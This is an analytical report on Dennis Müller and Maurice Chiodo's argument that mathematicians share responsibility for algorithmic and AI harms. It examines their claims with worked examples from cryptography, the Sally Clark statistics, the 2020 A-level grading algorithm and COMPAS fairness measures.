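# Dennis Müller's argument that mathematicians bear responsibility for AI and algorithmic harms

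## Who Dennis Müller is and what he means by ethics in mathematics

Dennis Müller is a researcher in mathematics education at the University of Cologne. He argues that mathematical work is never ethically neutral, and that the people who do it share responsibility for its effects on society, including those of algorithms and AI systems. He has made this case alone and, more often, with the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo. They call their subject ethics in mathematics, the study of the moral questions that arise when people do, teach and apply mathematics.

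Chiodo started this work on ethics in mathematics in October 2015, when he was a new postdoctoral researcher in the Cambridge mathematics faculty. He recalls in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) that he was lecturing third-year students on the theory of computation on the day of a careers fair, and spent the last nine minutes telling them that mathematicians build powerful tools and should think about who they give them to. The students applauded. Colleagues showed almost no interest in a seminar series on the subject, so he gave the first lecture himself on 22 April 2016. He developed the early ideas with Piers Bursill-Hall, the faculty's long-serving lecturer in the history of mathematics.

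Müller joined in 2017 as a mature-age undergraduate who had studied at Bonn. He contributed ideas to the lectures and helped to run the student society that hosted them, becoming its president in 2018. That summer he, Chiodo and Bursill-Hall took on nine students to look for more case studies, and the course became the eight lectures that Chiodo has given since. The lectures are optional and have no exam, and because a student society hosts them, the faculty has no say over the content. Lectures two to four show that ethical issues exist in mathematics, and lectures five to seven argue that they arise in all of it.

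Müller was a founding member of the Ethics in Mathematics Project, which publishes research papers and teaching materials. Chiodo says the Project also began that summer, but other records point to an earlier date. According to Chiodo's biography on the publisher's page for a forthcoming book, Chiodo, Müller and Shah's *Embedding Ethics and Sustainability in Mathematics Teaching*, he founded it in 2016. In April 2018, the University of New South Wales was already announcing a conference run by the Project (*Jim Franklin invited to speak at world's first-ever conference on ethics*, 2018).

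He went from Cambridge to RWTH Aachen University as a graduate student, and then to Cologne. He is an affiliate of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Cambridge institute where Chiodo now works. According to the Centre's page *Dennis Müller*, he held a fellowship in professional ethics at Auschwitz in 2022 and studied German engineers' role in the Holocaust. Several other researchers share his name, including one at the University of Rostock's Institute of Mathematics.

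### The main texts

- 2018: Chiodo and Bursill-Hall, *Four Levels of Ethical Engagement*, a discussion paper of the Project.
- 2018: Chiodo and Müller, *Mathematicians and Ethical Engagement*, a short article in the newsletter *SIAM News*.
- 2022: Müller, Chiodo and Franklin, *A Hippocratic Oath for Mathematicians?*, a survey of earlier calls for a professional oath or code.
- 2022: Müller alone, *Situating "Ethics in Mathematics" as a Philosophy of Mathematics Ethics Education*, which came out in a printed volume in 2024.
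- 2023: Chiodo and Müller, *Manifesto for the Responsible Development of Mathematical Works*, a working tool for practitioners and managers.
- 2023: Müller and Chiodo, *Mathematical Artifacts Have Politics*.
- 2024: Chiodo and Müller, *A Field Guide to Ethics in Mathematics*, an introduction for working mathematicians.
- 2025: Müller alone, *Towards a Critical Pragmatic Philosophy of Sustainable Mathematics Education*.
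- February 2026: Chiodo and Müller, *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*.
- March 2026: Müller alone, *The Ethical Turn in Mathematics Education*.
- October 2026: Chiodo alone, the *Primer*, with thanks to Müller for his comments throughout.

The three papers here that Müller wrote alone are about education. Most of what he says to people who build algorithms is in papers he co-wrote.

### The neutrality claim

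Müller and Chiodo argue against the neutrality claim, the view that mathematics has no ethical content and so only its users answer for its effects. They believe most mathematicians hold this view, usually without having thought about it much. Chiodo and Bursill-Hall wrote in 2018 that many mathematicians feel their subject is "value-free" and "inherently extra-ethical", a passage that the logician Roman Kossak quotes in *Is there Ethics in Mathematics?* (2025). They compared this attitude to that of arms makers who say that people, not guns, do the killing. Chiodo reports that when he asks new students each year what ethics in mathematics means to them, typical answers include "Mathematics can't hurt anyone" and "It's not the mathematics, it's what people do with it".

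The first of those answers denies that mathematics can do harm at all, while the second accepts that harm may well follow but holds only the user responsible. Someone could agree that a theorem is morally inert and still hold the person who applied it responsible. Müller and colleagues took roughly this position in 2022. Pythagoras' theorem, they wrote, "cannot have an ethics as it is a proposition, not an action". Following Paul Ernest, a philosopher of mathematics education, they blamed part of the confusion on the word "mathematics", which names both a body of truths and something people do. They argued that only the second can have an ethics. In his own article that year, Müller also started from the premise that mathematical practice is a form of human action and that human action is never ethically neutral. A year later he and Chiodo went further and argued that the products of mathematics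 have politics too, which is harder to reconcile with the remark about Pythagoras' theorem.

In the *Field Guide*, Chiodo and Müller define ethics in mathematics as the study of the moral principles of all mathematical practice, with an emphasis on the responsibilities of those who engage in it. They sort its questions into three overlapping areas: keeping mathematics a stable body of knowledge, the mathematical community itself, and the impact of mathematics on society and the planet. Whether to credit an AI system as the author of a proof belongs mainly to the first two, while a bad lending model belongs to the third.

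The word "all" matters in that definition because ethical reflection on mathematics used to go field by field. Müller observes that it usually followed a dramatic event, such as the atomic bomb or the 2008 financial crisis. The Project instead looks for what holds across every field. Its stated aim is to prevent harm, but it offers no theory of what harm is. Ernest, whom Müller quotes, noted that the Cambridge course relies on everyday common sense to recognise harmful applications, and thought this was probably appropriate for undergraduates. Common sense is a weaker basis for telling every working mathematician what they owe to strangers.

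### Levels 0 to 4

Chiodo and Bursill-Hall's discussion paper also introduced a scale of how mathematicians engage with ethics, and Chiodo and Müller wrote about it in *SIAM News* the same year. The discussion paper's title refers to four levels because the lowest level is numbered zero.

- Level 0 is the belief that there is no ethics in mathematics. A mathematician at this level hands over an algorithm and regards whatever happens next as the user's affair.
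- Level 1 is the realisation that mathematical work raises ethical issues. The example in *Mathematicians and Ethical Engagement* is a construction project: the mathematician counts environmental damage in the optimisation, as well as time and money.
- Level 2 means speaking out to other mathematicians. A manager might put safety and ethics on the agenda when setting a team its tasks.
- Level 3 means taking a seat at the tables of power, as Cédric Villani, a winner of the Fields Medal, did when he ran for public office in France.
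- Level 4 means calling out the bad mathematics of others. The Royal Statistical Society did this for Sally Clark, whom a British court had convicted of murdering her two children partly on a paediatrician's flawed statistics.

"Bad mathematics" here can mean a plain error, as in the Clark case, or correct mathematics that someone gives too much authority or uses to harm people. For the second kind, Chiodo cites Cambridge Analytica, the firm that used data science to target and manipulate voters in 2016, and the mathematician Paul-Olivier Dehaye, who helped journalists expose it. He thinks this kind is much harder to challenge publicly. The mathematics is correct, so an outsider has nothing obvious to object to, and the critic gets no paper or promotion for speaking up.

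Chiodo says that the levels measure how far an activity takes mathematicians from their own mathematics, that a person can jump between them in any order, and that a higher level is not better. But in 2022 Müller called Level 4 the highest level of ethical awareness, and a scale that begins with denial is hard to read as anything other than a grade. Lucy Rycroft-Smith, Müller, Chiodo and Darren Macey strengthened that impression in 2024, when they adapted the scale for schoolteachers and added a Level −1 for people who actively obstruct ethics in mathematics.

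In *The Ethical Turn*, Müller later calls his own level-based approach underspecified because it measures how deeply a person engages but leaves open what ethical mathematics would be. Educators who see school mathematics as training for industry and educators with progressive ideals could both score well while disagreeing about nearly everything.

The scale comes with an empirical claim that most mathematicians are at Level 0, but the evidence for this is thin. Chiodo and his colleagues draw on years of lecturing and conversation, mainly at Cambridge. Müller conceded in 2022 that he knew of no survey or interview study of how mathematicians see the ethics of mathematics. Kossak, who puts himself at Level 0, does not recognise the mathematicians that Chiodo and his colleagues describe.

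### Who counts as a mathematician

Few people who build credit scores or language models have "mathematician" in their job title, so an argument about mathematicians' duties might seem not to apply to them.

Müller and two colleagues decline to define a mathematical profession. Mathematics has too many uses, they say, to be a profession in the way that medicine is, and they don't expect that to change soon. The one clear exception they know of is actuaries, who work out insurance rates from mortality data. In the mid-nineteenth century, some new British life insurers collected premiums for years on extravagant promises and then went broke. Parliament regulated the industry and left much of the policing to actuaries, who have had licences and codes of ethics ever since. Statisticians are perhaps halfway to being a profession. No register exists for anyone else who does mathematics, and Müller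 and his colleagues think none is needed, because ethical duties arise from the foreseen effects of a person's work, whatever their title.

They ask instead about expert mathematical work, which they say produces characteristic problems wherever it is done. The expert is usually far from the people affected. Someone who designs a credit-scoring algorithm, for example, will probably never meet the applicants a bank rejects because of it. Most people who use the product also cannot follow the technical details, so they cannot catch mistakes.

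By that test, data scientists and AI developers are included, though the 2022 article does not quite say so. It describes computer science and AI as neighbouring fields that also lack a professional body but have reflected far more on ethics than mathematics has. Chiodo is more explicit in the *Primer*, which extends the subject to "all mathematically-powered technologies". He and Müller had already written with Mitja Sienknecht about educating AI developers whose systems affect decisions to use force.

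The test is ambiguous in the Clark case, because "expert mathematical work" could mean that duties come from doing the work or from having the expertise. The paediatrician was not a mathematician, but he did mathematics in court that helped send an innocent woman to prison. On the first reading, he had those duties. Chiodo's treatment of him fits the second, under which he was only someone whose errors a real mathematician should have called out.

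For ethical questions, Müller, Chiodo and Franklin distinguish pure from applied mathematics by the aim of the work. Work is pure when its aim is abstract mathematical truth, and applied when its aim is to solve a problem outside mathematics, so one person's work on the same topic can be pure one year and applied the next. Universities instead divide the two by content, counting number theory, algebra and topology as pure and statistics and optimisation as applied.

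A problem about codes shows the difference. In RSA encryption, each user publishes a number N, the product of two large primes, and an exponent e. A sender encrypts a message m by raising it to the power e and keeping the remainder after division by N. Suppose Alice and Bob use the same N with exponents e₁ and e₂ that have no common factor, and a colleague sends them both the same message, encrypted as c₁ and c₂. An eavesdropper can find integers a and b for which ae₁ + be₂ = 1. Working with remainders throughout, c₁ᵃ · c₂ᵇ = m^(ae₁ + be₂) = m, so the eavesdropper recovers the message without breaking either key.

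As a statement about whole numbers, this is pure mathematics and no cause for worry. Chiodo and Müller use such a shared-N problem to put students in the position of someone who notices the shared N. They ask students whom they should tell, and whether the answer changes if Alice and Bob are wanted by the police and the eavesdropper is a police analyst. They also ask what students should do if the arrest warrant comes from a country with a history of human rights violations.

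The 2022 authors accept that pure research raises fewer and less urgent ethical issues, because its consequences are usually remote and hard to predict. But they argue that people trained in number theory or algebra still have to ask what their employers and end-users are doing with the results. The consequences can also arrive quickly. Müller recalls that the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy was still calling quantum mechanics useless in 1940, a few years before the atomic bomb.

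Sorting mathematics by purpose also splits a single piece of it among several people. One proves a theorem out of curiosity, another turns it into a method, a third fits the method to a company's data, and a manager who doesn't understand the mathematics decides where to use the result. This raises the question of what the people who did the mathematics are responsible for when a model or algorithm causes harm.

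## Why he says mathematical work is not neutral and its makers are responsible

Müller argues most fully against the claim that mathematics is neutral in *Mathematical Artifacts Have Politics*, which he wrote with Chiodo in 2023. That paper is about mathematics itself and does not assign blame to anyone. The reasons for holding mathematicians responsible come from other papers.

### The argument in six steps

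The title adapts that of *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, an essay by the political theorist Langdon Winner (1980). Winner considered the idea that machines and structures have political qualities, so that people can judge them by more than their efficiency. His best-known example is the overpasses Robert Moses built across New York's parkways. On Winner's account, Moses had them built too low for buses in order to keep out poor and Black New Yorkers. He thought other technologies were political because they cannot run without a particular social arrangement.

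Müller and Chiodo begin with a long list of uses of mathematics, from prediction to punishment, to show that some mathematical artifacts have politics. Then they argue that all of them do:

1. Politics is any action that involves or affects someone, directly or indirectly, as a person or through their values, norms, wishes or desires.
2. Everything a human or a machine does is political in this sense. It always affects someone, or someone supports or opposes it, or it relates to someone's values.
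3. Doing mathematics is full of choices, even where each line of an argument follows from the line before.
4. Those choices reflect the desires, needs or norms of the mathematician or of someone else, such as a funder, a manager or a user.
5. So every mathematical decision is political.
6. So every mathematical artifact, meaning the product of any mathematical task that a person or machine performs, has politics.

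They accept that "2+3=5" is political too. They say its politics include the familiar notation and counting system, and the norm of writing a true equation in that system, although other societies have counted differently.

Premises 3 and 4 add very little to the argument. If everything anyone does is political, then proving a theorem is political, but so is every other activity, and the argument needs no facts about mathematics to show this. Müller and Chiodo call their conclusion "extremely benign and radical", and "benign" is accurate. But the conclusion does not contradict a mathematician who calls her work neutral, because she usually means that it takes no side in a moral or political dispute.

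They say the definition is morally necessary because without it there would be "moral vacuums" in which people could do harm without anyone judging them. This doesn't follow, because someone can hold that every act is open to moral judgement, and so judge the harmful ones, while finding that many others, such as adding up a shopping bill, are neutral.

The step from decisions to artifacts has a separate problem. The definition is about actions, and a theorem is not an action, so Müller and Chiodo need the further premise that a product takes on the politics of the decisions behind it. Suppose two mathematicians prove the same theorem, one to impress a hiring committee and the other to improve a missile. Nobody could infer either motive from the theorem. Müller and Chiodo would probably reply that an artifact has a "spectrum of politics", which depends on its social and historical circumstances.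 That may be so, but then its politics come from those circumstances and not from the maker's values.

The missing premise is much more plausible where a choice changes the product. A low overpass stops a bus whatever the builder intended. Similarly, somebody designing a credit-scoring model decides what counts as a good borrower, which data to use, and how bad it is to refuse a person who would have repaid, and different decisions lead to different people being rejected. Chiodo makes the same point about machine learning. Developers can get two different algorithms from one data set by changing the incentives and cost function in training, so he finds it close to nonsense when they announce what "the data says". In "2+3=5", by contrast, the visible choice is the notation, and "II + III = V" expresses the same fact.

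Müller and Chiodo read Winner as arguing that all technical artifacts have politics. But Winner described two ways a technology can be political, which doesn't show that every technology is. Their own argument has the same gap, because its examples are mostly models and algorithms but its conclusion also covers arithmetic.

### The equation behind the bomb

Their most interesting example is the neutron diffusion equation, which governs how neutrons multiply and spread in a material such as uranium:

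∂Φ/∂t = ((σ − 1)/τ) Φ + (λ²/3τ) ∇²Φ

Here Φ is the density of free neutrons, σ the average number of neutrons that a fission releases, τ the average time between fissions, and λ the average distance a neutron travels before a nucleus absorbs it. Each fission uses up one neutron and releases σ new ones, so the first term makes the density grow. The second term describes neutrons spreading out and leaking through the surface of the uranium. If the lump is large enough, fission adds neutrons faster than they leak out, and the chain reaction grows uncontrollably. For a sphere, assuming the density at the surface is zero, this happens when the radius exceeds πλ/√(3(σ − 1)). Chiodo remembers calculating a minimum radius for a bomb as an undergraduate, and finding it strange that the course included nothing about the consequences.

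According to Müller and Chiodo, the discovery that a bomb needed only an obtainable amount of uranium was enough to shift the war effort, before anyone had built anything close to one. They conclude that the equation behind this discovery had "ambition deeply embedded into it". But ecologists use an equation of the same form to calculate how large a patch of water must be to sustain a plankton population. Governments acted because of the equation together with measurements for uranium and a world war, so the example does not show ambition in the mathematics.

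In this case, just knowing the answer had consequences, so calculating it and passing it on were already serious acts. That counts against the claim that mathematics has no effect until someone uses it.

### Can Pythagoras' theorem have politics but no ethics?

The 2022 paper holds that Pythagoras' theorem cannot have an ethics because it is a proposition. "2+3=5" is also a proposition, so by the same reasoning it is hard to see how it can have politics.

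Müller and Chiodo write of teaching students "the politics, and hence ethics, of artifacts", which treats ethics as following from politics. They therefore can't argue that a theorem has politics, which they say is neither good nor bad, but no ethics.

A better reading separates the proposition from the piece of writing. An artifact is something a person or machine produces, and Müller and Chiodo do speak of the norm involved in *writing down* a true equation. The two papers then agree. The fact that two and three are five has no politics because nobody made it, but every written statement of it has an author, a notation and an occasion. However, this reading drops the radical part of the 2023 paper, whose stated aim is to refute the political neutrality of mathematical *knowledge*. A defender of neutrality can readily accept that writing is something people do. Writing alone in *The Ethical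 Turn*, Müller later named a "latent tension" between ethics, which is always local, and the belief in a universal, neutral mathematics. He presents it as a theme in other people's work and doesn't resolve it.

Chiodo's lectures are closer to the 2022 position. He tells students that "Mathematics on its own gives absolute truth, but with absolutely no meaning", and then asks how much money someone has who starts with $2 and earns another $3. They say $5. He points out that tax at about 30% takes 90 cents of the $3, which leaves $4.10. Both sums are correct arithmetic, but the students wrongly assumed that earnings simply add up, which is a claim about money. He also argues that the *pursuit* of mathematics is never objective, because taste, funding and the hope of praise influence which truths people look for. Both points are about what people do with mathematics, and both are convincing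 without the claim that arithmetic itself is political.

### What a duty of care adds

None of this yet shows that anyone is responsible for harm. Müller and Chiodo say explicitly that calling an artifact political does not establish whether it is good or bad, or how anyone should act. They need moral premises to reach those conclusions.

Müller and colleagues draw mainly on the law of negligence. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), the wooden wheel of a new Buick collapsed and injured the driver, who had bought the car from a dealer and so had no contract with the company. Buick had bought the wheel from another manufacturer and failed to inspect it. Judge Cardozo held that if a product is dangerous when badly made, and the manufacturer knows that people other than the buyer will use it without testing it again, the manufacturer must make it carefully, "irrespective of contract".

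*Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932) is the British counterpart. Mrs Donoghue fell ill after drinking ginger beer that Stevenson had manufactured and a café had sold. The bottle had a decomposed snail in it. Lord Atkin held that people must take reasonable care to avoid acts and omissions that they can reasonably foresee are likely to injure their neighbours. He defined neighbours as people "so closely and directly affected" by an act that the person acting ought to have them in mind.

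The comparison fits algorithms well in one respect. Like Mrs Donoghue with her opaque bottle, a loan applicant has no contract with the person who built the scoring model and no way to test it. Müller and colleagues add that failing to try to foresee an effect is no excuse if the effect was reasonably foreseeable, so a developer can't excuse herself by saying she never thought about the applicants.

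The legal comparison is weaker in other respects. The 2022 paper summarises the principle as liability for any harm one could reasonably foresee, but Atkin asked only for reasonable care, so a careful builder whose model still hurts someone may have done nothing wrong. Both cases concerned bodily injury from a defective product. Courts are much slower to award damages for purely financial loss, and a harmful model may be working exactly as its owner wants. Legal action also mostly targets the company, while mathematicians are usually employees. Müller and colleagues acknowledge this last difficulty. They answer that technical skill gives employees knowledge their employer may lack, for example that someone could re-identify the people in supposedly anonymous data. Whether to share that knowledge, they argue, is the employee's own ethical choice.

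Most of these legal differences matter less if the cases only illustrate the moral rule that people should take reasonable care not to cause harm they can foresee. Hardly anyone rejects that rule, but people disagree about how much a mathematician can foresee.

### A credit model and a theorem

The builder of a credit-scoring model knows that it will wrongly refuse some loan applicants, and she can find out a lot about which ones. If she scores people by their Facebook friends, as consumer advocates accused the lender Lenddo of doing, she can predict that someone with a good record will lose a loan because a friend repaid late. She can do something about this by checking the error rates for different groups, dropping the variable or telling the bank about the score's limits. She may disagree with others about what is fair, but the applicants are still her neighbours in Atkin's sense, even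 if she never meets them.

A number theorist's theorem can end up being used in surveillance. Chiodo and Müller wrote in 2018 that, after the revelations about mass surveillance, even "the most ardent purists in number theory or algebra" can no longer leave the implications of their work to ethicists. Chiodo's lectures give a detailed example.

Two strangers on the internet can use a method called Diffie–Hellman to agree on a secret key. They publicly fix a prime p and a number g. One chooses a secret number a and sends gᵃ, the other chooses b and sends gᵇ, and both can then compute gᵃᵇ. Throughout, they keep only remainders after division by p. An eavesdropper has to recover a or b, which is very hard. The best general attack, the number field sieve, comes from algebraic number theory. Almost all of its computation depends only on p, so an attacker who does that part once can quickly break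 every later exchange that uses the same prime. Many programs shared a prime because their developers wanted to spare users the few moments it takes to find a suitable new one. In 2015 a team of security researchers estimated that the computation for one 1,024-bit prime would take 45 million core-years. A state could do that in under a year with hardware costing hundreds of millions of dollars. The researchers suggested that the US National Security Agency may have done so.

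What each person in this chain could foresee varies greatly. A nineteenth-century mathematician studying number fields worked before the internet existed. The programmers who reused a prime could have asked what would happen if somebody broke it, though most experts thought primes of that size were safe. The agency, if it did this, acted knowingly. The remote theorist fails Atkin's test because the proof did not closely and directly affect any identifiable people. Number theorists now know their subject is used for spying, but they can't work out what precaution to take just from knowing that some theorem may one day hurt someone. They could only give up number theory, and then the world would lose secure banking too.

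By contrast, a number theorist who finds a much faster way to break Diffie–Hellman today can name the systems at risk and warn their operators before she publishes. Müller and colleagues mention this practice, which computer scientists call responsible disclosure. So the 2018 remark about purists is right about some number theorists but much too broad as a claim about all of them.

The example also counts against the 2022 paper's sorting of cases by purpose. Someone might look for the faster method out of pure curiosity, and the danger would be just as foreseeable. Purpose is useful only as a clue to how near the consequences are.

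Even in applied work, harms can be hard to foresee. Müller and colleagues admit that the moral problems of mathematical work often become obvious only after people start using it, and that nobody can mathematically predict many of the harms that come from feedback loops. The philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that everyone causally involved in a large system should share the blame for a bad outcome, whether they knew or not. Müller and colleagues reply that if everyone is to blame, then nobody is. They say that in practice developers build systems to produce certain major outcomes, and that Google's PageRank does what its designers meant it to do. That is a fair answer for outcomes the designers wanted, but most of the harms in dispute are side effects, and for those the argument depends on what somebody should have noticed.

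### Seeing behind the formulae

In 2018 Chiodo and Müller argued that mathematicians have to be the first to notice problems: "We are the only ones who can see behind the formulae." Judges struggle with sentencing algorithms, they wrote, and electoral commissions barely understand the methods behind targeted advertising. Six years later, in the *Field Guide*, Chiodo and Müller still held that there are issues only mathematicians are properly placed to address or even identify.

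People who see a danger that others can't see have a stronger reason to speak up, much as a doctor on a plane has more reason than the other passengers to help someone who collapses. Müller and colleagues add that medicine and law developed professional ethics partly to stop their members from exploiting clients who have to take advice on trust.

But the doctor didn't cause the collapse. Special insight supports a duty to warn and explain, and that duty falls on any competent mathematician who notices the problem, whether or not she built the model. She is answerable for the harm only if she contributed to it or failed to act when she should have. Taken literally, the premise would even excuse the wrong people, because a manager could say that he couldn't see behind the formulae and had to leave the ethics to those who could.

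The word "only" is also an exaggeration, judging by Chiodo and Müller's own evidence. Müller and colleagues describe mathematicians who modelled Covid-19 in care homes without asking anyone who worked in one, and who overestimated how well the homes were shielded from outside infection. The knowledge they lacked wasn't mathematical. The *Field Guide* itself advises mathematicians to seek help from lawyers, social scientists and others. It would be more defensible to say that mathematicians' knowledge is necessary but not sufficient.

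The following argument is this report's analysis, not a view that Müller or Chiodo puts forward in these papers. The special-insight premise depends on somebody being able to read the formulae. Chiodo notes that a modern language model may contain around a trillion learned parameters, and that publishing them doesn't make them easy to scrutinise. The developer of such a network can't read its decision rule any better than the person it affects. She still knows what data went into it, what the training rewarded and which tests she skipped, so her duty shifts from explaining the rule to disclosing how little anyone understands it. Even that remaining insight shrinks as AI systems do much of the coding and mathematics. According to the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), mathematical proofs are supposed to impart an understanding of why their conclusions are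 true, and named authors take responsibility for correctness. Someone who signs a machine's proof or ships a machine's code can take responsibility for it without understanding it. If responsibility rested on special insight, it would diminish as people understood less. The duty of care is a better basis because it doesn't require that insight. Buick was at fault for selling a car with a wheel it had neither made nor inspected.

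### Orders and students

Chiodo and Müller also reject the excuse "I'm just doing my job", which they call the Nuremberg defence. Chiodo explains the relevant law in lectures. The Nuremberg trials allowed superior orders to reduce a punishment but not to remove guilt. Under the 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court, orders excuse a person only if she was legally obliged to obey, she did not know the order was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. A data scientist can normally resign, so she would struggle to meet even the first condition.

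The rules that reject following orders as an excuse concern war crimes and similar offences. Most lending models are legal, so these rules don't show that building one is wrong. They do support the more modest point that a manager's instruction doesn't settle whether the work is right. A junior analyst with little say over a project may still deserve less blame than the person who ordered it.

Chiodo goes further and argues that designers are responsible for their work even if they never use it. He cites the EU's AI Act, which puts separate obligations on the providers who develop AI systems and the deployers who use them, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. This refutes his students' usual first answer, that only the user of an algorithm could be accountable. But it doesn't quite show that the individual mathematician is accountable, because a provider is whoever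 develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. If the programmer is an employee, the provider is the company.

Chiodo and Müller say that academics who prove theorems and sell nothing would have to ask what their students do after graduation, even if research were beyond all ethical consideration. A lecturer with hundreds of students can be practically certain that some will build systems that affect strangers, though she can't say which students or which systems. Chiodo extends the point to letters of reference, which he thinks academics are never obliged to write. He asks his students whether they would write one for somebody seeking a nuclear research job in a country at war with their own.

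Graduates are adults who make their own decisions, so their teacher is not to blame for the models they build. It is more reasonable to ask her to prepare them for problems she can foresee. It is less clear that this has to happen in a mathematics department. Chiodo and Müller accept in the *Field Guide* that many of the ethical concerns apply to computer scientists and engineers, or to everybody, but answer that they still apply to mathematicians. That is a good reason for mathematicians to learn ethics, but someone else could teach it to them. The case for a mathematics lecturer is strongest for problems like the reused prime, where a student must understand the number theory to see that anyone is in danger.

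## The algorithmic harms he cites and what he asks developers to do

Müller and Chiodo support their argument with real cases of harm, though in the best-known case no mathematician caused the harm. *Mathematical Artifacts Have Politics* gives most of these cases no more than a clause, and Chiodo tells the stories in his lectures. The cases differ in who did the mathematics, what went wrong and whether anyone could have foreseen it.

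### Sally Clark

Sally Clark was an English solicitor whose sons Christopher and Harry died suddenly in December 1996 and January 1998, aged 11 weeks and 8 weeks. In November 1999 a jury convicted her of murdering both, by ten votes to two. The paediatrician Sir Roy Meadow had told the jurors that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was about 1 in 73 million.

The statistician Philip Dawid, in *Statement of Professor A. P. Dawid*, which he wrote for her appeal, traced this figure to a study of about 470,000 births. The researchers had picked out three warning signs: a smoker in the household, no wage coming in, and a mother under 27 who already had a child. For families with none of these, like the Clarks, they estimated 0.117 cot deaths per 1,000 births, or 1 in 8,543. Squaring that rate gives Meadow's figure:

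1/8,543 × 1/8,543 ≈ 1/73,000,000

The chance that two things both happen is the chance of the first times the chance of the second *given the first*. Squaring is therefore right only if a family that has lost one baby to cot death is at no greater risk of losing the next. But brothers share genes and a home, and one death is evidence that something they share raises the risk. If the next baby's risk were 1 in 100, an invented number, the chance of two cot deaths would be about 1 in 850,000. Dawid thought it would be hard to rule out a chance of 1 in a million or higher. The rate of 1 in 8,543 was also uncertain, because it was probably based on a handful of deaths.

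Even a correct figure would have measured only how rarely two cot deaths happen, not the probability that Clark was innocent. The jury already knew that two babies had died, and double murder is also very rare. Of 649,489 babies born in England and Wales in 1996, 14 were murdered in their first year. Dawid squared that rate, following Meadow's method, and got a chance of less than 1 in 2 billion for two murders in one family. By the same reasoning, the jury could have used this number to rule out murder.

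The two explanations have to be compared with each other. Dawid imagined 150 million families like Clark's, with double cot deaths in 1 family in 5 million and double murders in 1 in 15 million, which gives 30 families with two cot deaths and 10 with two murders. If we know only that Clark's family is one of these 40, the probability of cot death is 30/40, or 75%. Medical evidence can change that. If the signs on the bodies were five times as likely after murder as after cot death, the odds would be 5 to 3 in favour of murder. Dawid made up these numbers to show the method, but they also show that the statistics alone could neither convict Clark nor clear her.

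The error was Meadow's, but the study made it easier to commit by giving the risk to a later child in such a family as possibly as low as 1 in 8,543, with only a brief caution that other causes might run in families. Any competent statistician could have foreseen how the number would mislead a jury, but nobody at the trial asked what it could be used to show.

According to the court record, the Royal Statistical Society's intervention played a smaller part in Clark's release than Chiodo says. After her first appeal failed in October 2000, the Royal Statistical Society (2001) objected publicly to the calculation, and its president wrote to the minister responsible for the courts. In the *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002), he called the figure invalid and said that reading it as the chance of innocence was a mistake known as the prosecutor's fallacy. The mathematician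 Ray Hill had also contacted Clark's husband and written a paper on the case, according to Times Higher Education's *Acquittal was just a chance in 73 million*.

But the successful appeal rested mainly on medical evidence, as the judges explained in the Court of Appeal's *Clark, R v* (2003). Laboratory results that the trial lawyers had never seen suggested that Harry might have died of an infection. The statistic was the other ground. The judges did not need to examine it fully, but thought it would probably have been enough to allow the appeal, according to a summary in *Practice and Procedure*, from the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association. Clark died of alcohol poisoning a few years later, according to *Numbers Don't Lie?*, an article from the European Consortium for Mathematics in Industry.

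Statisticians explained the error, but she was freed mainly because of new medical evidence. Dawid (2004) wrote that influential people on both sides of the case had relied on dubious statistics. The case is good evidence that mathematicians should speak up about other people's mistakes, but it provides little evidence about harm from their own work.

### The 2020 A-level grades

In 2020 the British government cancelled school exams because of Covid-19. It asked Ofqual, the exam regulator for England, to calculate grades for pupils in their final year. According to Chiodo, teachers ranked their pupils in each subject, and Ofqual then assigned grades in rank order so that the spread of grades matched the school's results in that subject over the previous three years. Teachers also predicted each pupil's grade, but Ofqual ignored the prediction for most pupils.

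Suppose 20 pupils take chemistry at a school where 10% of earlier pupils got an A. Under this rule, only the two highest-ranked pupils get an A. If five pupils deserved one, three miss out. No pupil can get an A at a school where nobody got one in the previous three years.

Ofqual made an exception for groups of fewer than five pupils, which were too small for the statistics, and gave them their teachers' predictions. The predictions were much higher on average than the calculated grades, and private schools had more of these small groups. About four in ten calculated grades were lower than the teacher had predicted, 39% by one grade and 3% by two, according to Chiodo. The grades mainly decided who could go to university. After four days of public anger, the government withdrew the calculated grades and used the teachers' predictions.

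Ofqual could have foreseen the harm without running the algorithm, because its rule meant that a strong pupil at a historically weak school would get too low a grade. A committee of MPs warned in July that the system might disadvantage poorer pupils. In April the Royal Statistical Society had offered Ofqual two independent experts, but the society objected to the confidentiality agreement that Ofqual wanted them to sign.

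Unlike in the Clark case, people with statistical training built the grading method that caused the harm, though ministers asked for it and Ofqual's leaders approved it. The calculation was done correctly. Chiodo complains that ministers asked mathematicians to predict something mathematics cannot predict, and that the mathematicians produced grades nobody could prove wrong. No individual pupil's grade could be proved wrong because the pupils never sat the exam, but a team could have partly tested the method on an earlier year, when pupils did sit it.

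In a podcast interview, The Good Robot's *What on Earth is Ethical Maths?*, Chiodo blames the way mathematicians learn. Students do exercises that require them to compute a number without considering whether they should, so when a boss says "compute the A level grades of these students", they do it by reflex. He offers no evidence about the people at Ofqual, who may have had many other reasons to do what a minister wanted. Refusing would not have solved the problem either, because somebody had to give the pupils grades, and the predictions that replaced the algorithm favoured pupils with generous teachers.

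### Fairness measures that contradict each other

Some American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated Black people as high risk much more often than white people. Northpointe, which made the program, replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups, which can be true even if ProPublica's claim is also true.

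Suppose a program flags likely reoffenders in two groups of 1,000 people. In group A, 500 people will reoffend, and in group B, 200 will. In each group, the program flags 70% of the people who will reoffend, and 70% of its flags are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 350 | 140 |
| All flags | 500 | 200 |
| False flags | 150 | 60 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
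| False-positive rate | 150/500 = 30% | 60/800 = 7.5% |

Someone in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get a false flag as someone like them in group B. To see that this is not a quirk of the numbers, let p be the share of a group who will reoffend, t the share of those people whom the program flags, and v the share of its flags that are correct. Then:

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t

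If t and v are the same for both groups but p is not, then unless every flag is correct, the false-positive rates must differ. The program also fails another common test, demographic parity, which requires it to flag the same share of each group. It flags half of group A and a fifth of group B.

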